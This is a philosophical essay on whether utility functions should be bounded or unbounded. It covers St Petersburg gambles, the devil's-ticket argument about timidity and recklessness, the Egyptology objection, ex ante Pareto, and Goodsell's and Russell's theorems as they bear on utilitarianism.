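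If we allow only gambles with a finite average, like this one, the contradictions disappear. A coin flip between two such gambles also has a finite average. A gamble's average stays finite when Lin learns that an event of probability p has occurred, because this multiplies the chance of any outcome by at most 1/p. Within this class, expected utility satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It also satisfies the countable sure-thing principle, so Lin's mistakes can't arise. The proof that made a gamble better than itself fails because it uses a mixture of all the outcomes, which isn't allowed even though each outcome is.

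In 1993 Wakker gave axioms for preferences of this kind, replacing Savage's P7 with a condition about cutting off extreme outcomes. Roughly, if a gamble is better than some gamble with finitely many outcomes, it must still be better when we cap its prizes at a high enough level. A person who satisfies these axioms ranks gambles by expected utility, including gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and her utility function can be unbounded as long as the expected utilities are finite.

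This preserves most of what someone means when she says that an unbounded function summarises her values. But whether it works depends on her beliefs as well as her values. Suppose a second person has the same beliefs about how many people will exist, but her utility is the square of the number of happy people. Each possible number then adds 3/4ᵏ × 4ᵏ = 3 units, so her expected utility is infinite. The first person would have the same problem if she came to think that large populations were more likely. She also can't use her utility function to evaluate the St Petersburg gamble, even as a thought experiment, although she would surely prefer a version with an extra unit added to every prize.

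There is also reason to doubt that an ideally careful reasoner's probabilities would shrink fast enough. In 2007 Peter de Blanc considered a reasoner who gives some probability to every hypothesis that fits her evidence and that a computer program could express. Her probabilities may be hard to calculate, but each is at least some positive amount that a computer could calculate. De Blanc proved that if her utility function is computable and unbounded, her options have no well-defined expected utility.

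As in Pascal's mugging, the reason is that short programs can describe enormous outcomes. A program for the hypothesis that her choice will save 2ᵏ people needs only a fixed set of instructions and the digits of k. If shorter programs are more probable, the hypothesis's probability can therefore fall as slowly as a constant times 1/k². Leaving out that constant, the hypothesis adds about 10 lives to the expected number saved when k = 10, about 2,600 when k = 20, and more than a million when k = 30. Even if the constant is tiny, these contributions eventually become large as k increases.

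Real people don't have beliefs like these, so de Blanc's result doesn't prevent an unbounded function from describing a person's preferences. But it gives reason to doubt that they could keep both the function and a finite average after thinking as carefully as possible about what the world might be like.

She might respond by lowering the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how much would be at stake if it were true. One person's choice does seem especially unlikely to decide the fate of 2¹⁰⁰ others, since so few people could be in that position. But a participant in an online discussion points out that a universe might contain that many people without any of them having special influence. The rarity of such influence is no reason to doubt that this universe exists, and its possibility alone could make the expected number of happy lives infinite whatever she does.

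For lives that she can't affect, the coordinator could compare options by their differences. Goodsell describes a theory by the philosopher Mark Colyvan in which we subtract one option's utility from the other's in each possible case and then average the results. Saving ten people adds ten to the total however many others exist, so with the linear function it is exactly 10 units better than doing nothing. She can therefore choose even if the expected population is infinite. The method fails when the number of people she might save has no finite average, as in the hypotheses about 2ᵏ people. She would then need some other reason to think those hypotheses improbable, or a further rule for ranking her options.

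## The costs of a bounded utility function

A bounded utility function gives every gamble a finite expected utility, so a person who has one is never in Lin's position. That person's difficulties come from much simpler gambles, with only two or three possible outcomes.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. If she accepts, he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and her chance of getting them by 0.999.

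| Swaps made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.368 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

An hour later she has made 50,000 swaps and will almost certainly die that night. Each swap looked like an improvement, but her last ticket looks far worse than her first.

Every theory of which gambles are better must be timid, reckless or intransitive. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if a slight cut in the chance of some prize can matter more than any increase in its size, however strictly we define "slight". If a theory isn't timid, then for any ticket offering a chance of a prize, there is a better ticket with a slightly lower chance of a large enough prize. Finitely many such swaps bring the chance as close to zero as we like. If "better than" is also transitive, the last ticket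 is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless. Wilkinson used a similar series to argue for recklessness, but Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unpalatable and don't choose between them.

A person who ranks gambles by expected utility is timid exactly when her utility function has an upper limit. Suppose T more years of life have utility T/(T + 40), which reaches half its upper limit at 40 years. She accepts five swaps and then keeps her 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years, because no number of extra years could make up for losing another thousandth of that chance. If we replace 40 with 40 billion, so that utility reaches half its limit at a lifespan a billion times longer, she accepts only nine more swaps, for a total of fourteen.

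A person can refuse one of the devil's swaps without being timid. If dying has utility 0 and T years have utility 1 + log₁₀ T, she accepts 998 swaps and then loses interest in tenfold increases. But her function has no upper limit, so the devil can tempt her again by multiplying the years by a hundred, and later by larger multiples.

### Someone who takes every swap

Many people might accept all 50,000 swaps if the devil offered them one at a time, but refuse to swap the first ticket directly for the last. No utility function, bounded or unbounded, can fit these preferences, because it would have to give each ticket a higher expected utility than the one before, yet give the last ticket a lower expected utility than the first.

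A reader's comment on Francis's *Summary*, which explains the paper's argument for non-specialists, suggests how someone could come to have such preferences. The comment describes three dice, with faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1; 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2; and 6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. All three average 3.5, but the second usually beats the first, the third usually beats the second, and the first usually beats the third. A person who always picks the option that will probably turn out better therefore has preferences that form a circle. She would also accept every one of the devil's swaps, because each new ticket gives her more years except in the few cases where it fails and the old one would have worked. But she would not trade the first ticket for the last, because the last one almost never works.

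If she decides that her preferences are a mistake, she can correct them to fit either a bounded or an unbounded function. One earlier proposal was to find the consistent preferences that keep as many of her own as possible. This favours an unbounded function, because she would have to change her mind only about exchanging the first ticket for the last. With a bounded function she would have to change many more preferences, because each swap she accepts must raise the utility of the prize by a factor of at least 1/0.999. If no life is worth more than a billion times as much to her as one more year, she can accept at most about 20,700 swaps and must refuse more than 29,000.

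But all these swaps rest on the same judgement, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. She may also be surer that she doesn't want to die tonight than she is of anything about a life of 10^20,000 years. A bounded function misdescribes her values only if, after thinking it over, she would still accept swaps that lower its expected value.

The same test applies to the other costs. If a utility function implies an odd preference, that counts against it as a description of a person only if she doesn't have that preference. But a moral theory can fail because it implies that people should have a bad preference, even if many of them already do.

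Timidity is harder to defend as a moral theory than as an account of what someone wants for herself. A person might be content with 100,000 years of life. But Francis changes the prize to other people's lives, so that each ticket saves ten times as many as the one before. He thinks it is clearly morally better to take another ticket, no matter how many one has already taken.

Beckstead and Thomas give another argument against timidity about saving lives. Suppose a rescuer thinks a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number. We can turn the 10 per cent gamble into a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a far larger number in a thousand steps. Each step multiplies by ten the number she saves with probability 9.9 per cent, and reduces by one the number she saves with the other 0.1 per cent. She has to reject at least one step, even though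 it is 99 times as likely to save a vast number of extra people as to lose one. As with the chocolate bar, she can reply that the gain comes in a world that already has many survivors and the loss in one that has few.

### Where the limit lies

A bounded utility function must have a limit, and any particular limit can look arbitrary. The rescue coordinator's refusals determine how high hers can be. If she would rather save ten people for certain than take a chance p of saving any number, however large, she can give equal weight to at most 10/p lives.

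| Chance of success at which she refuses every prize | Most lives she can count equally |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 trillion |

Someone who would rather save ten people for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number can't value all of the roughly eight billion people alive equally. If she values the first ten million equally, saving more adds nothing. Her choices therefore conflict with her statement that every life matters equally. If she refuses such gambles only when the chance is one in a billion, her choices need not conflict with that statement.

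A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argued that a limit on utility must be either so low that it looks like insensitivity to numbers or so high that it makes no practical difference. A limit equivalent to almost ten billion lives partly answers this objection, because it can leave every rescue of people now alive unaffected and still rule out the billion-to-one long shot. But this requires a utility function that is nearly straight until just before the limit and then flattens suddenly. A person with a smoother function, such as n/(n + 9 billion) for n lives saved, still refuses the long shot, but the last of eight billion people she saves counts for only 28 per cent as much as the first.

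She might also be unable to say why her limit isn't 10 per cent higher, but that limit can still describe what she values. Someone who would give up an hour's leisure for twenty dollars, but not for nineteen, usually can't explain the exact figure either. If she wavers over a range of odds, a range of limits describes her equally well.

A moral theory needs a better answer, because its limit is supposed to apply to everybody. The present size of humanity, a candidate discussed earlier, would have given a limit about a quarter as high a century ago. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a similar difficulty for people who ignore small chances. The mathematician Condorcet set his cut-off at 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. He reasoned that this difference wouldn't worry anyone. That explains his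 choice of number, but hardly shows that it is right to ignore a smaller chance when billions of lives depend on it.

### Happy lives in ancient Egypt

In the early 1980s, the philosophers Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit objected to averagism on the grounds that our choices today shouldn't depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson uses this Egyptology objection against people who reject recklessness.

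Suppose a person's utility depends on n, the number of happy lives there have ever been, and equals n/(n + 1 million). She can save a million people for certain, or toss a coin and save three million if it lands heads. If nobody else has ever lived, the certain rescue has an expected utility of 0.5 and the coin toss 0.375, so she chooses the certain rescue. If ten million people lived happily in ancient Egypt, the figures are 0.9167 and 0.9188, so she tosses the coin. Her preference changes at exactly two million Egyptians. She would therefore have a reason to find out how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before deciding, although nothing she does can affect them.

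But unbounded functions can have the same problem. With the square-root function, her preference changes at 125,000 Egyptians. The problem comes from diminishing returns, so a person with a linear function avoids it. Barrett argues more generally that reckless people face some of the same difficulties as people who reject recklessness.

One kind of bounded function avoids it too. Russell's example is −2⁻ⁿ, which rises towards 0 as n, the number of happy lives, grows. Adding any number of Egyptians multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same positive fraction, so it never changes which gamble is better. Counting lives in billions makes the function level off more slowly. But a person with that function would refuse any coin flip that risked a billion lives, however many it might save, because losing a billion lives would lower her utility by its current distance from 0, and no number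 of lives saved could raise it by that much.

If we extend the function −2⁻ⁿ to negative values of n, to represent unhappy lives, it falls faster and faster, with no lower limit. Someone with this utility function would then accept a serious loss for certain to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough disaster. Russell proves that, given some further assumptions, anyone whose choices don't depend on known facts about ancient Egypt must be reckless about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both.

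One of those assumptions is that a big enough improvement far away can always make up for a loss nearby. Someone who rejects it can add together two bounded functions, one for nearby lives and one for distant ones. The lives of ancient Egyptians then make no difference to her choices about people here, and her total utility is still bounded above and below. This is awkward as a moral theory, because moving happy people from one region to another could make the world better or worse. But it is quite believable as a description of what a person values, since many people care differently about those around them than about strangers in the distant past.

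A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* suggests that the objection matters less for small additions to a large total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small range, so changing the number of Egyptians scales the benefits of both options by about the same factor and rarely changes which is better.

The coordinator can also avoid the Egyptology objection if she cares only about the lives she might save. Her earlier rescues might then affect her choices, but it is less strange for a person to become more or less cautious after saving a million people than after learning about ancient Egypt. The objection therefore counts against a bounded description only if the person described cares about the total number of happy lives and would still refuse to let ancient Egypt affect her choice. It is more serious for a moral theory that ranks whole worlds by the total good in them.

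### Uncertainty about distant lives

Beckstead and Thomas describe a stranger case, in which a person doesn't know how many people live in a galaxy she can't affect. Suppose her utility for n happy lives is n/(n + 1,000), and she can add lives here in one of two ways.

| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.001 | Probability 0.499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
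| Option A adds here | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| Option B adds here | any number | 0 | 0 |

Option B is 500 times as likely to add lives, and can add as many as we like. But A has an expected utility of about 0.5005, while B's is always below 0.5, so she chooses A. If she knew that the distant galaxy was empty, she would choose B whenever it added at least a million lives.

Russell agrees that this is bizarre, but shows that we can't simply require that distant lives never matter. Let W be a St Petersburg gamble with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. We then toss a coin. If it lands heads, gamble X gives one life, and if it lands tails, X gives one less than twice the result of W. Gamble Y is the same with heads and tails reversed. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on, so W stochastically dominates both. So if distant lives never mattered,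 having the result of W in both galaxies would be better than having X here and Y there. But X and Y always add up to twice the result of W, so the total number of lives is the same either way.

A rule limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids this contradiction and is enough for Beckstead and Thomas's argument. Russell doubts that we have much reason to believe the limited rule once we know that the general one is false. Still, the case in the table is simple, and people may keep their judgement about it even if they can't state a general rule.

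Uncertainty about the past can also make a person with a bounded function favour long shots, which she may have hoped the bound would prevent. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Suppose a citizen's utility for n happy lives is n/(n + 1 billion). If the records are true, there have been 99 billion happy lives. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they are false, in which case there have been hardly any. One more happy life adds about 10,000 times as much utility if the records are false as it does if they are true. She would therefore prefer an act that adds one happy life only if the records are false to an act that adds nine only if they are true.

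This effect also comes from diminishing returns, and the square-root function can produce it with larger numbers. But the effect weakens the case for a bounded function as a moral theory, because avoiding long shots was one of its main attractions.

### Gambles that are better for each person

The objections so far have concerned lives nobody can affect, but Kosonen argues that a bounded function can also lead a person to reject what is better for everyone involved. This violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that one gamble is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. The coordinator in the earlier example violated it by refusing a coin toss that each of ten million people in danger wanted.

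The conflict can arise even if the people's own utility functions are just as curved as hers, and not only when they are less cautious than she is. Suppose w units of wellbeing have a utility of w/(w + 1) for each person, and she ranks outcomes by T/(T + 1 million), where T is everyone's total wellbeing. She can give everyone a quarter of a unit for certain, or toss a single coin that gives everyone one unit on heads and nothing on tails.

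Each person prefers the toss, which has an expected utility of 0.25 for them, to the certain option, which has 0.2. If there are a million people, her expected utilities are also 0.25 and 0.2, so she agrees. If ten million people face the same prospects, her expected utilities are about 0.45 for the toss and 0.71 for the certain option, so she overrules all of them just because there are more of them.

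She could avoid this by adding up people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, instead of applying a curve to their total wellbeing. But if any number of people could exist, the sum has no limit. She could assume a maximum population, but Kosonen replies that we can't be certain there is one, and that even a very large maximum would lead to choices that seem reckless.

People who ignore small chances also violate ex ante Pareto, as Kosonen points out, so the principle gives no reason to prefer their view to a bounded function. Restricting the principle to finite groups and ordinary odds wouldn't help the person with the bounded function, because the example has ten million people and a fair coin.

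Her best reply is still that a single coin decides everyone's fate, and she wants to avoid an outcome where they all get nothing. This raises no difficulty for describing what someone values. A grandmother might prefer that her ten grandchildren each keep a small inheritance rather than all stake it on one coin toss, even if every grandchild would take the bet. Her preferences are understandable, and a utility function can represent them. The Pareto objection is a reason to think she shouldn't impose them on her grandchildren. It would count against describing someone with a bounded utility function only if that person, on reflection, always defers to what is better for each person.

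### Near the lower limit

If utility also has a lower limit, additional suffering must eventually make an outcome only very slightly worse. Kosonen gives an example with two gambles on a coin toss. The first creates many unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. The second creates vastly more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. If the unhappy lives in the first gamble already bring utility close enough to the lower limit, the second gamble is better, because the extra lollipop adds more utility than the extra unhappy lives subtract.

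A lower limit also makes a person willing to take extreme risks with terrible outcomes. Suppose the badness of n people suffering torture is n/(n + 1 million). The certain torture of a million people then has a badness of 0.5. A coin toss between no victims and any number above a million has an expected badness below 0.5, so she would choose the toss even if losing meant the torture of a trillion trillion people. Beckstead and Thomas consider a lower limit less plausible than an upper one, partly because of risks like these.

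A defender of bounded utility can point out that people sometimes take risks to avoid a sure loss, as most did in one version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease study. But the worst outcome in that study was 600 deaths, and most people made the opposite choice when the options were worded differently. It is much harder to believe that someone who would toss the coin when it risked three million victims would be just as willing to toss it however large the number.

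This cost therefore counts against a lower limit on utility both as a description and as a moral theory. Most people would probably refuse the coin toss once it could harm enough victims, and would do so for the victims' sake. Their utility could still have an upper limit, but with only an upper limit they would have to accept some sure loss to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a bad enough outcome. Someone who refuses both that sure loss and the coin toss with enough victims has preferences that no utility function fits.

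## Whether an unbounded function can still be a moral target

Even if no unbounded utility function fits anybody's preferences, a moral theory could still require people to follow one. A total utilitarian might accept that the rescue coordinator will refuse the one-in-a-billion chance however many people it might save, but say that she ought to take it if the number is large enough. To object, we need a reason to think that nobody ought to have preferences that fit an unbounded function.

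### An argument from the axioms

According to one argument from an online discussion, an unbounded function can't be a moral target. A moral theory describes the preferences of an ideally good person who has to choose under uncertainty. Such a person's preferences contain no obvious mistakes, so they satisfy axioms like Savage's, which imply that utility is bounded. An unbounded function doesn't describe those preferences, so a moral theory that requires us to follow one is wrong.

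Yudkowsky's slogan that "the utility function is not up for grabs" doesn't answer this argument. The argument's defender agrees that preferences aren't up for grabs, but thinks a utility function only records them. We should first ask which gambles an ideal person would choose and then see what function fits, instead of starting with a function we like.

The defender also gives a reason to trust the axioms over the belief that utility rises in proportion to the number of lives. We draw both from familiar situations and have to apply them in very unfamiliar ones. The belief is a precise claim about quantities that we learned from small numbers, so it could easily fail for huge ones. The defender expects the axioms to hold everywhere because they are short, simple conditions on choices.

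But P7 is the only one of Savage's axioms that rules out an unbounded function. It implies that no gamble is better than all its prizes. This is true of every gamble with finitely many outcomes, the only kind we have much experience judging. P7 extends the claim to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, so it too could fail in cases we have little experience judging.

The defender allows that a moral theory could consistently use an unbounded function for finite gambles only. It would then need another rule for the rest, and the defender doubts that the result would still be utilitarianism. Goodsell proved that such rules exist, although they leave many comparisons open. Such a theory could still condemn the coordinator's refusal, because in the simple version of her choice the long shot either works or fails. In a real rescue, either result could have further consequences without any clear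 limit, so restricting the function to finite gambles might exclude the choices we actually face.

### Whether the axioms need their own defence

A commenter replied by asking what makes breaking the axioms a mistake. The person's own preferences can't, since those are what we are judging. If some other standard does, we need a reason to accept it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't give one, because it only proves what follows if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms.

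The commenter asks why we should prefer a consistent moral theory that leaves out some of what we value to an inconsistent one that includes all of it. A person might simply want her morality to be consistent. That would be one more preference to weigh against the others, and she might care about it less than about saving lives.

This commenter accepts transitivity but has rejected independence and continuity for years, even after reflection. An opponent answers that real preferences can't be inconsistent, and that more reflection would reveal a consistent set. The commenter asks how much more reflection would be enough. If we treat every lasting violation as a sign that the person hasn't reflected enough, nothing could count as evidence against the opponent's claim.

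However, someone who rejects independence has no utility function of the relevant kind, so this reply doesn't show that an unbounded one could be a moral target. A defender of unbounded utility has to keep the axioms for finite gambles and reject only what goes beyond them. Another participant in the discussion takes this approach and treats the proof that utility is bounded as evidence that something is wrong with the axioms. Euclid's axioms also seemed obviously true of physical space until physicists found that they weren't. The participant offered no replacement for Savage's axioms, but Goodsell's principles are one candidate.

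A different participant defends consistency by arguing that it requires very little. A person only has to rank possible worlds, and she can put any world she is happy with at the top. But the linear, square-root and saturating functions all rank worlds the same way and rank gambles differently, so ranking worlds doesn't settle the choice between bounded and unbounded utility. The commenter also worries about replacing our values with consistent ones that are merely close to them. The two sets of values might agree in ordinary cases, but a person who pursued the replacement as far as possible could end up with a world she never wanted.

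The participant who proved that an unbounded function can make a gamble better than itself says that giving up unbounded utility would be the easiest way to avoid the contradiction. But it isn't clear that we are free to do so, because having unbounded utility is just having certain preferences. The participant suggests that someone committed to those preferences should instead stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty and stop ranking gambles altogether. In this view, we never really choose between lotteries, only between situations whose results we don't know, and we might compare those situations directly.

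The suggestion doesn't include a method for making these comparisons, and one reader of the proof thought it was close to despair about deciding under uncertainty. It would also leave no utility function to call unbounded, because someone who doesn't rank gambles doesn't have one.

### How Savage corrected himself

Savage once revised his own preferences to satisfy an axiom. The version of Allais's two choices that he considered had prizes half as large as those given earlier. Like many other people, he at first preferred the certain prize, A, to B, and the smaller chance of a larger prize, D, to C. He then imagined that the result depended on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

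| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The last 89 tickets make no difference to either choice, and on the first 11, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. Savage asked himself which he would rather have if he knew that one of those 11 would come up. He preferred the certain prize, so he kept A, switched from D to C, and concluded that his preference for D had been an error.

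This was a reasonable way to let an axiom correct a preference. Savage saw from the table that he had given two answers to what he now regarded as one question. Once he had answered that question by itself, he no longer wanted D. For someone who counts the disappointment of missing a guaranteed million as part of the outcome, the two choices aren't the same question, and the table gives her no reason to change her mind.

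Some people react to the proofs about unbounded utility as Savage did, by correcting their views. One reader reports giving up unbounded utility because of the proof that it makes a gamble better than itself. If that reader no longer thinks that enough lives could justify any gamble, however unlikely it is to succeed, the correction is as reasonable as Savage's.

Savage found one answer when he divided his choice into cases, but his method doesn't settle the matter for people who still think an unbounded function can be a moral target. Lin, for example, gets opposite answers depending on whose St Petersburg ticket she divides into cases. Whatever result she imagines for her own ticket, she prefers the stranger's, and whatever result she imagines for the stranger's, she prefers her own.

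A critic could say that this is why Lin should correct her preferences and care less about very large sums, but neither way of dividing the cases shows that she already does. Savage discovered which of two prizes he preferred, whereas Lin would have to change how much she values something to satisfy a principle. She may decide that the principle justifies the change, but she can also reasonably decide that it doesn't.

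### Losses that take infinitely many bets

Betting arguments are supposed to show that she has no such choice, because her preferences would lead to a certain loss. In McGee's version the loss is certain only if she accepts infinitely many bets, and nobody will ever finish offering them. If her preferences are bad only because they lead to this loss, she can ignore it, since it will never happen.

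The critic might instead say that the bets illustrate a fault in her preferences even if nobody makes them, so the number of bets doesn't matter. But the critic then has to explain why it is a fault to accept each of infinitely many bets and reject them all together, and can't do so by pointing to the money she would lose.

Lin's loss takes only two decisions, so she can't dismiss it in the same way. But it requires someone who could tell her the result of her ticket however large the prize was. Suppose the stranger at her door can count only the first thousand tosses. If her ticket wins within a thousand tosses, she pays $100 to swap it for his. If not, he can tell her only that it took longer, and she keeps her ticket.

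By her own standards, she should now let the stranger in. For each prize that takes more than a thousand tosses, she can win with her own ticket or, in nearly every other case, with his. That almost doubles her chance of each of those prizes, which is worth far more to her than $100. She should also let him in if he can count to a trillion, or to any other fixed number.

The critic can reply that Lin isn't certain there is any such limit, and can set the trap only for cases without one. People who believe in unbounded utility can't easily object, since they usually refuse to assume such limits. Anyone who accepts Goodsell's answer to Jeffrey, that each prize needs only some chance of being real, should probably also give some chance to a stranger who can report any result.

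Even so, a participant in another discussion argues that doing worse by one's own standards is only as regrettable as the actual loss. Giving up something one values is also a loss by one's own standards. A person who bounds her utility to avoid Lin's trap may have to choose an even chance of a chocolate bar over an even chance of saving 990 million people, and a coin toss is enough to set up that choice.

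### A dilemma for utilitarians

Utilitarians have a further reason to care about these principles, which they use to argue for their theory. Harsanyi's theorem combines the axioms of expected utility with ex ante Pareto. Other arguments for utilitarianism rely on separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.

According to another argument, utilitarians must reject either a principle used to argue for utilitarianism or a natural extension of one. If they keep an unbounded function, they violate the countable sure-thing principle. The same arguments support this principle and the ordinary sure-thing principle, which Harsanyi's theorem needs. If they apply a bounded function to total wellbeing, they violate ex ante Pareto and separability, as the coordinator did when she refused the coin toss that ten million people wanted.

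Two theorems show that giving up the axioms of expected utility while keeping the moral principles is not enough to avoid the problem.

### The red button and the blue button

Goodsell proved the earlier theorem, published in 2021, about a principle called Anteriority. According to Anteriority, two gambles are equally good if each possible person has the same chance of existing in both, and the same chances of each level of wellbeing if they do exist. Anteriority is weaker than ex ante Pareto because it never implies that one gamble is better than another.

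In Goodsell's illustration, God tosses a coin until it lands tails, counts the tosses, and then presses a red or blue button at random. If there were n tosses, pressing the blue button creates 2ⁿ people on Saturn. You have to connect one of the two buttons to Jupiter, so that pressing it creates 2ⁿ people there. We can suppose they would all be equally happy.

If you choose red, exactly one planet gets new people. If you choose blue, either both planets do or neither does.

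| People created | Chance if you choose red | Chance if you choose blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The table continues in the same way. Your choice doesn't change any possible person's chance of existing on either planet, so Anteriority implies that the buttons are equally good. But both buttons give the same chances of creating 4, 8, 16 and so on happy people, and in the remaining cases red creates two happy people while blue creates nobody. If more happy people are better, red stochastically dominates blue, so red is better.

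The proof also assumes transitivity and that it doesn't matter which people have the good lives. About the value of adding people, it assumes only that there is some level of wellbeing at which adding two people makes things better or worse. Happy lives don't have to be good, since we could suppose instead that the new people would be miserable, in which case blue is better.

The proof doesn't depend on expected utility or on an unbounded utility function. A person who applies the saturating function to the number of happy lives also has to choose red, so bounding utility doesn't save Anteriority. Goodsell concludes that we should reject Anteriority.

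We could restrict Anteriority to gambles in which only finitely many people might exist. That avoids the contradiction above, but total utilitarians still have a problem if there is no limit to how well a life can go. Suppose Ann and Bob will certainly exist. In the first gamble, they always get the same amount of wellbeing as each other: 2 units with chance 1/2, 4 with chance 1/4, 8 with chance 1/8 and so on. In the second, a fair coin flip determines which of them gets only 2 units, and the other gets 4 with chance 1/2, 8 with chance 1/4, 16 with chance 1/8 and so on.

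In both gambles, Ann and Bob each have a 1/2 chance of 2 units of wellbeing, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, so even the restricted principle implies that the gambles are equally good. But their total wellbeing is 4, 8, 16 and so on in the first gamble, and 6, 10, 18 and so on in the second, with the same probabilities. A total utilitarian who accepts stochastic dominance must prefer the second gamble, although it is no better for Ann or for Bob.

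### Making up for losses far away

In a theorem published in 2023, Russell proves that no ranking of gambles satisfies stochastic dominance, separability and Compensation together. Compensation is the assumption that a large enough improvement far away can always make up for a loss nearby, and vice versa. It is weaker than the assumption it replaces from Russell's example with two galaxies, that only the number of happy lives matters.

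Utilitarians can't easily give up Compensation. If it doesn't matter who has the good lives or where they live them, putting equally happy people in one galaxy makes up for emptying another. As Russell describes it, rejecting Compensation might mean that a galaxy's value can become saturated, so that improving it further would never make up for a large enough loss elsewhere. A utilitarian couldn't accept that, though someone who cares separately about nearby and distant lives could.

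Utilitarians could reject stochastic dominance instead. Russell derives it from two ideas, that gambles with the same chances of the same outcomes are equally good, and that one gamble is better than another if it is sure to turn out better. The decision theorists Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane gave up the first idea. Russell objects that it would then matter morally which series of coin tosses determined how many people lived, even if every series gave the same chances. He finds the second idea even harder to reject, because we rank gambles to get better outcomes.

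### What utilitarians can reply

A utilitarian can answer that these theorems are a problem for nearly everyone. Prioritarians and averagists also think it doesn't matter who has the good lives, so they can't keep general versions of both stochastic dominance and Anteriority either. Utilitarians might still satisfy more of these principles, or violate them less badly, than their rivals.

But discovering that Anteriority is false removes some of the support for utilitarianism. It doesn't weaken the position of egalitarians who care how unequal people end up. They never accepted Anteriority, because it ignores whether Ann and Bob get the same amount. This doesn't show that egalitarianism is more likely to be true than utilitarianism, only that the gap between them is smaller than utilitarians thought.

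Another reply is to apply the moral principles only when we know what will happen. Separability among sure outcomes can still support the view that outcomes with more total wellbeing are better. The utilitarian can then choose among risks by some other rule, such as stochastic dominance with background uncertainty, but has to give up the claim that we should maximise expected total wellbeing.

A utilitarian who wants to keep that claim can restrict the principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell asks what could justify the restriction. We believe in separability because it seems absurd for distant lives to affect a choice that can't affect them, and that reason doesn't depend on how many outcomes a gamble has. If it is unreliable for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, perhaps we shouldn't trust it for gambles with finitely many.

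I think this objection is weaker than it looks. Order can change the result when we add infinitely many numbers, but that gives us no reason to doubt a shopping bill, because order never changes a finite sum. Similarly, Goodsell's and Russell's examples all use gambles whose average number of lives, or average wellbeing, is infinite. As long as every average is finite, the average total for two galaxies is the sum of the averages for each, so distant lives add the same amount to both options and can't change which is better. The average total for Ann and Bob likewise depends only on what each of them can expect.

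Within those limits, a utilitarian can use an unbounded function and keep separability, Anteriority, stochastic dominance and the countable sure-thing principle. The restriction is harder to accept in a moral theory than in a description of one person's preferences, because it has to hold for everyone the theory addresses, whatever they reasonably believe. Someone whose evidence made enormous populations likely enough would have no finite expected utility to maximise, and would need another rule in the situation where a utilitarian thinks the most is at stake.
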